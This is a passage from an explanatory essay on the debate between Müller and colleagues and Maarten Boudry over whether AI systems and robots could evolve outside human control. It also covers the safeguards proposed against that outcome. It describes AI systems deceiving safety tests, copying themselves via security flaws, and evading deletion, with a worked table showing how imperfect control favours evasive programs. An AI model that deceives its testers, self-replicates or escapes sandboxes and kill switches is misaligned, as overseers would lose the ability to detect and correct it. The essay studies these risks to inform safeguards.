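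An evolving system could harm people without being smarter than they are. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. A system could also do harm just by using resources that people need. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

Müller and colleagues consider breeding safer than ecological selection, but not safe. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't help them escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system deceive the people who control it.

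Müller and colleagues include AI that writes code for robots among the trends that push AI towards open-ended evolution. The risks they describe don't depend on robots, though, because a program doesn't need a body to manipulate people. They also acknowledge that AI systems still rely on people for maintenance. For hardware, that means repairs, spare parts and electricity.

### Boudry's reply

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but he doesn't think current techniques are bringing AI close to it. He condensed the argument into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, published in July 2026. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, whose breeders decide which of them reproduce.

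Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had introduced this comparison a year earlier in *The Selfish Machine*. The more that intelligent agents direct evolution towards their own goals, they argue, the less it resembles natural selection. AI developers can plan ahead and select for obedience, so there is no reason to assume that evolution will make AI selfish.

One of Boudry's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards ecological selection. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of leaving successors depends mostly on its scores in programming tests that people chose. That makes it a case of breeding, like AlphaEvolve's work on Google's chips. The evolved robots in earlier sections are also cases of breeding because, as Winfield notes, evolutionary robotics models artificial rather than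 natural selection.

Müller and colleagues objected that nobody has central control over AI models that anyone can copy and modify. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, and that no central authority created dog breeds either. If criminals select programs for their ability to attack computers, he argues, the harm comes from the criminals' aims. He also doubts that greater intelligence makes a system harder to control, because chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and remain as easy to control as before. The chess example is weak, however, because a chess program can only choose moves, so playing better gives it no new way to escape. An agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more opportunities to do so.

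Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. By the rule of thumb used earlier for factory robots, it takes about three million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass them all. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That shows people can keep control without knowing how an animal works. However, dogs had no way to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

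The reply to Boudry also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or spread by exploiting security flaws in other computers. These systems already have one of the abilities that ecological selection requires, but the experiments don't show that some variants consistently spread better than others and pass on that advantage. Müller and colleagues accept that the copying is not yet a result of evolution.

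Boudry thinks self-copying AI systems will probably escape into the wild at some point. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. That record is less reassuring about AI systems that could invent new attacks, because people invented most of the attacks those viruses used.

### Who controls reproduction

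The two sides disagree about how firmly people control the reproduction of AI systems, and about whether variants that evade human selection would leave more copies. Control can be partial. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as control over reproduction and calls house cats only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised. People may likewise have only partial control over the reproduction of AI models that anyone can download.

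Deception shows why the number of copies matters. Boudry argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving people, because succeeding does not affect its future copies. When developers notice deception, they train later versions to avoid it. But a deceptive model that nobody caught might pass its safety tests, reach more users and become the basis of the next version. Its deception would then have given it more successors, even if the model didn't want anything. Whether selection favours deception therefore depends largely on how often people detect it.

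Efforts to control programs can favour variants that escape control. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary programs and one evasive program, which is harder to detect. In each round, every program makes the same number of copies and then stops running. People delete 95% of the ordinary copies but only 80% of the evasive ones.

| Program | Copies made by each | Average number that survive | Number after ten rounds |
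|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| Evasive | 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.2 | None |
| Evasive | 4 | 0.8 | Probably none |

When each program makes ten copies, the evasive programs take over. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control will have this effect, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. When each program makes four copies, the evasive programs' share still grows, but the whole population dies out. Imperfect control can therefore work if copying is difficult enough.

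### Physical limits on copying

Copying a robot is much harder than copying a program. A program needs only a suitable computer, and people already run millions of computers. A robot needs motors, magnets, chips, energy and a workshop, all of which people own. None of the machines in the experiments described earlier could supply these for itself. If its owners stopped buying motors, a robot could not make working copies, however well it evaded inspection.

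*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that return to the wild, reports that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there, although some still do. Today's robots would do much worse, because no robot can make its own motors, whereas a feral pig can feed itself and breed without a farmer.

Slow generations are another obstacle, though a much weaker one for simple robots than for chips. Boudry thinks it would take thousands of generations of blind selection for a desire for dominance to evolve, and elsewhere he mentions millions. At 18 months per generation, as for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, 1,000 generations would take 1,500 years. The robots in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project take about four and a half hours to print and assemble, so 1,000 generations could take just over six months if each robot started on the next one immediately. Inherited learning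 and deliberate design could reduce the number of generations needed.

A program would not need to reproduce physically to spread through hardware that already exists. A virus can't make proteins by itself, so it uses the machinery of the cell it infects. Escaped software could likewise use existing data centres and robots. It might also get new hardware by paying or deceiving people. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans. A program with money could order circuit boards from a contract manufacturer, as companies do.

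At present, such a program would depend on many suppliers, any of which could refuse an order. This check would weaken as industry became more automated. In the economy that Binder models, machines would supply the materials, energy and labor, so people would control reproduction only through ownership and law.

### People and AI as one evolving unit

In these arguments, people are breeders outside the evolving population. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could instead evolve together as one unit. Complex cells arose through a similar merger, when two kinds of microbe formed a partnership and began to reproduce as one. Biologists call such changes major evolutionary transitions, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly 4 billion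 years.

People and AI would form a new evolutionary individual only if the combinations of the two met Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, so dependence on AI would not be enough. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way to meet these conditions. A law could require every person to have an AI device and require parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. The devices would not need to reproduce by themselves or become part of human DNA.

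Rules imposed from outside can make selection act on a whole community whose members would otherwise compete. Rainey describes an experiment with 60 communities of bacteria, each containing red and green cells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded 30 communities and started two new ones from each of the others. When they discarded communities at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix of red and green, both kinds survived. People did the choosing, so this was breeding. The experiment provides little evidence about whether human societies would adopt such rules or keep them for long enough.

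Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three ways in which AI could become part of human evolution.

| Role of AI | What reproduces | Would people and AI become one evolutionary individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared systems that influence people's lives | Only people | No, though selection could start to favour people who work well with AI |
| AI systems that reproduce by themselves | People and AI separately, at least at first | Possibly, if their reproduction became reliably linked |
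| AI that children inherit from their parents | People and AI together | Yes, if the combinations differed in reproductive success |

If people and AI evolved into one individual, people might not be the controlling partner. Complex cells formed from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which people provide reproduction and energy and AI manages information. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that people and AI could evolve as one individual without thinking as one.

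Human generations last decades, so evolution through parents and children would be far too slow to drive hardware improvement, but companies can change much faster.

### Markets as selectors

Companies already vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a company's AI systems stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, its owners could copy those systems to a new site and hire new people to work with them. New companies could then closely resemble the ones they came from. Inheritance in factories is weak when it relies on written plans, and copying the AI systems would strengthen it.

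Rainey describes a possible future in which competition then favours the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produce others like themselves. Rainey expects such companies to choose and keep workers partly by how well they follow the AI's routines. People would still own the machines, but an owner who rejected a profitable routine could lose business to one who accepted it.

In a looser sense, markets already select machines, since sales of a successful chip help fund its successors. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between AI companies would produce selfish AI through natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, according to the abstract in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). But they argue that even fierce market competition need not favour selfish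 traits, because buyers may prefer docile and obedient systems. RepRap supports their view for simple machines, since self-copying gave a printer little advantage with buyers.

However, buyers select only for qualities that they notice and care about. Müller and colleagues point out that markets can favour reaching customers quickly over safety. An AI design tool might produce excellent chips that worked best with later versions of the same tool. Companies would choose it for the chips, and each purchase would make switching more expensive. Designs that made people dependent could spread this way even though people made every purchase. Boudry would still call this breeding, and he would be right that people made the choices. But if companies could refuse only by losing business, human choice would be a weak check on what spread.

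Market competition is therefore a more immediate source of selection among physical machines than robots escaping into the wild. It doesn't require machines to supply their own parts, and people have good reasons to keep it going.

### Safeguards and their weak points

Both sides of the debate support some controls. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks people have often used this principle to block useful technologies, such as nuclear power, without counting the lost benefits. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

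Müller and colleagues propose that AI systems should need human approval before they deploy themselves or run on new computers. They would also treat model variants as genetic material, recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them before use. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. For hardware, the equivalent would be to track design files and approve each new design before a factory could make it.

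The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that control over reproduction would have to be central, absolute and complete. That would be very hard to achieve for software, because people can already download and modify many AI models. It is more realistic for advanced chips, which only a few factories can make.

Müller and colleagues recommend isolating evolving systems in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and releasing only those that people have tested and understood. However, the NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises the question of whether a deceptive system might seem safe until its release. Sandboxes also can't reveal everything about hardware, because it can behave differently in the physical world than in simulation, a difference known as the reality gap.

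Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators would not know when to apply such controls. They propose checking a system for five properties.

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its copies inherit prompts, memories, code or other changes.
- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects between variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading control.
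- It can act on its surroundings through tools such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records and set firm limits, such as a ban on systems acquiring cloud computing for themselves. Robot makers could easily adapt these records, since UBTech already tracks each robot's parts and test results. A lineage record would help people find every descendant of a faulty design, but only once they had discovered the fault.

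The most detailed proposal for physical machines is an older paper, *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), which identifies three risks from evolving robots. The robots could multiply until they used up local resources, as locusts do. They could evolve harmful ways to complete their tasks, such as taking houses apart for the stone. They could also become so capable that they ended up making decisions for people.

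To reduce these risks, Eiben and colleagues would allow robots to reproduce only in one or a few fabrication centres. Staff could limit the number of robots made each day, test each new one before releasing it, and shut down reproduction with a "kill switch". They could also check each robot's description for safety before building it and delete any description that failed.

Eiben and colleagues expect evolution to work against these controls. Robots might stop sharing data about what they do, so each would need a recorder like those in aircraft. Useful values built into the first robots might disappear in later generations unless the centre checked for them every time. Robots that people found lovable, such as ones with big eyes, might also leave more offspring, because people might give them extra energy or hesitate to use the kill switch.

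Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the centre, although Eiben and colleagues consider this very unlikely. As a precaution, they suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. Chips and motors could serve this purpose as long as robots can't make their own, but Eiben and colleagues expect this dependence to be temporary. Each increase in closure would weaken the safeguard and make the robots harder to control.

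Central fabrication would be practical for a project that builds ten robots a week. It would be much harder to impose on an automated industry with thousands of factories, where using the kill switch could stop production of essential goods. Governments competing over such industries might also be reluctant to accept limits on their own factories. One of the main reasons to evolve robots is to send them to places that people can't easily reach, such as the seafloor, deep mines and other planets. A fabrication centre there would have to run without anyone on site to inspect the robots.
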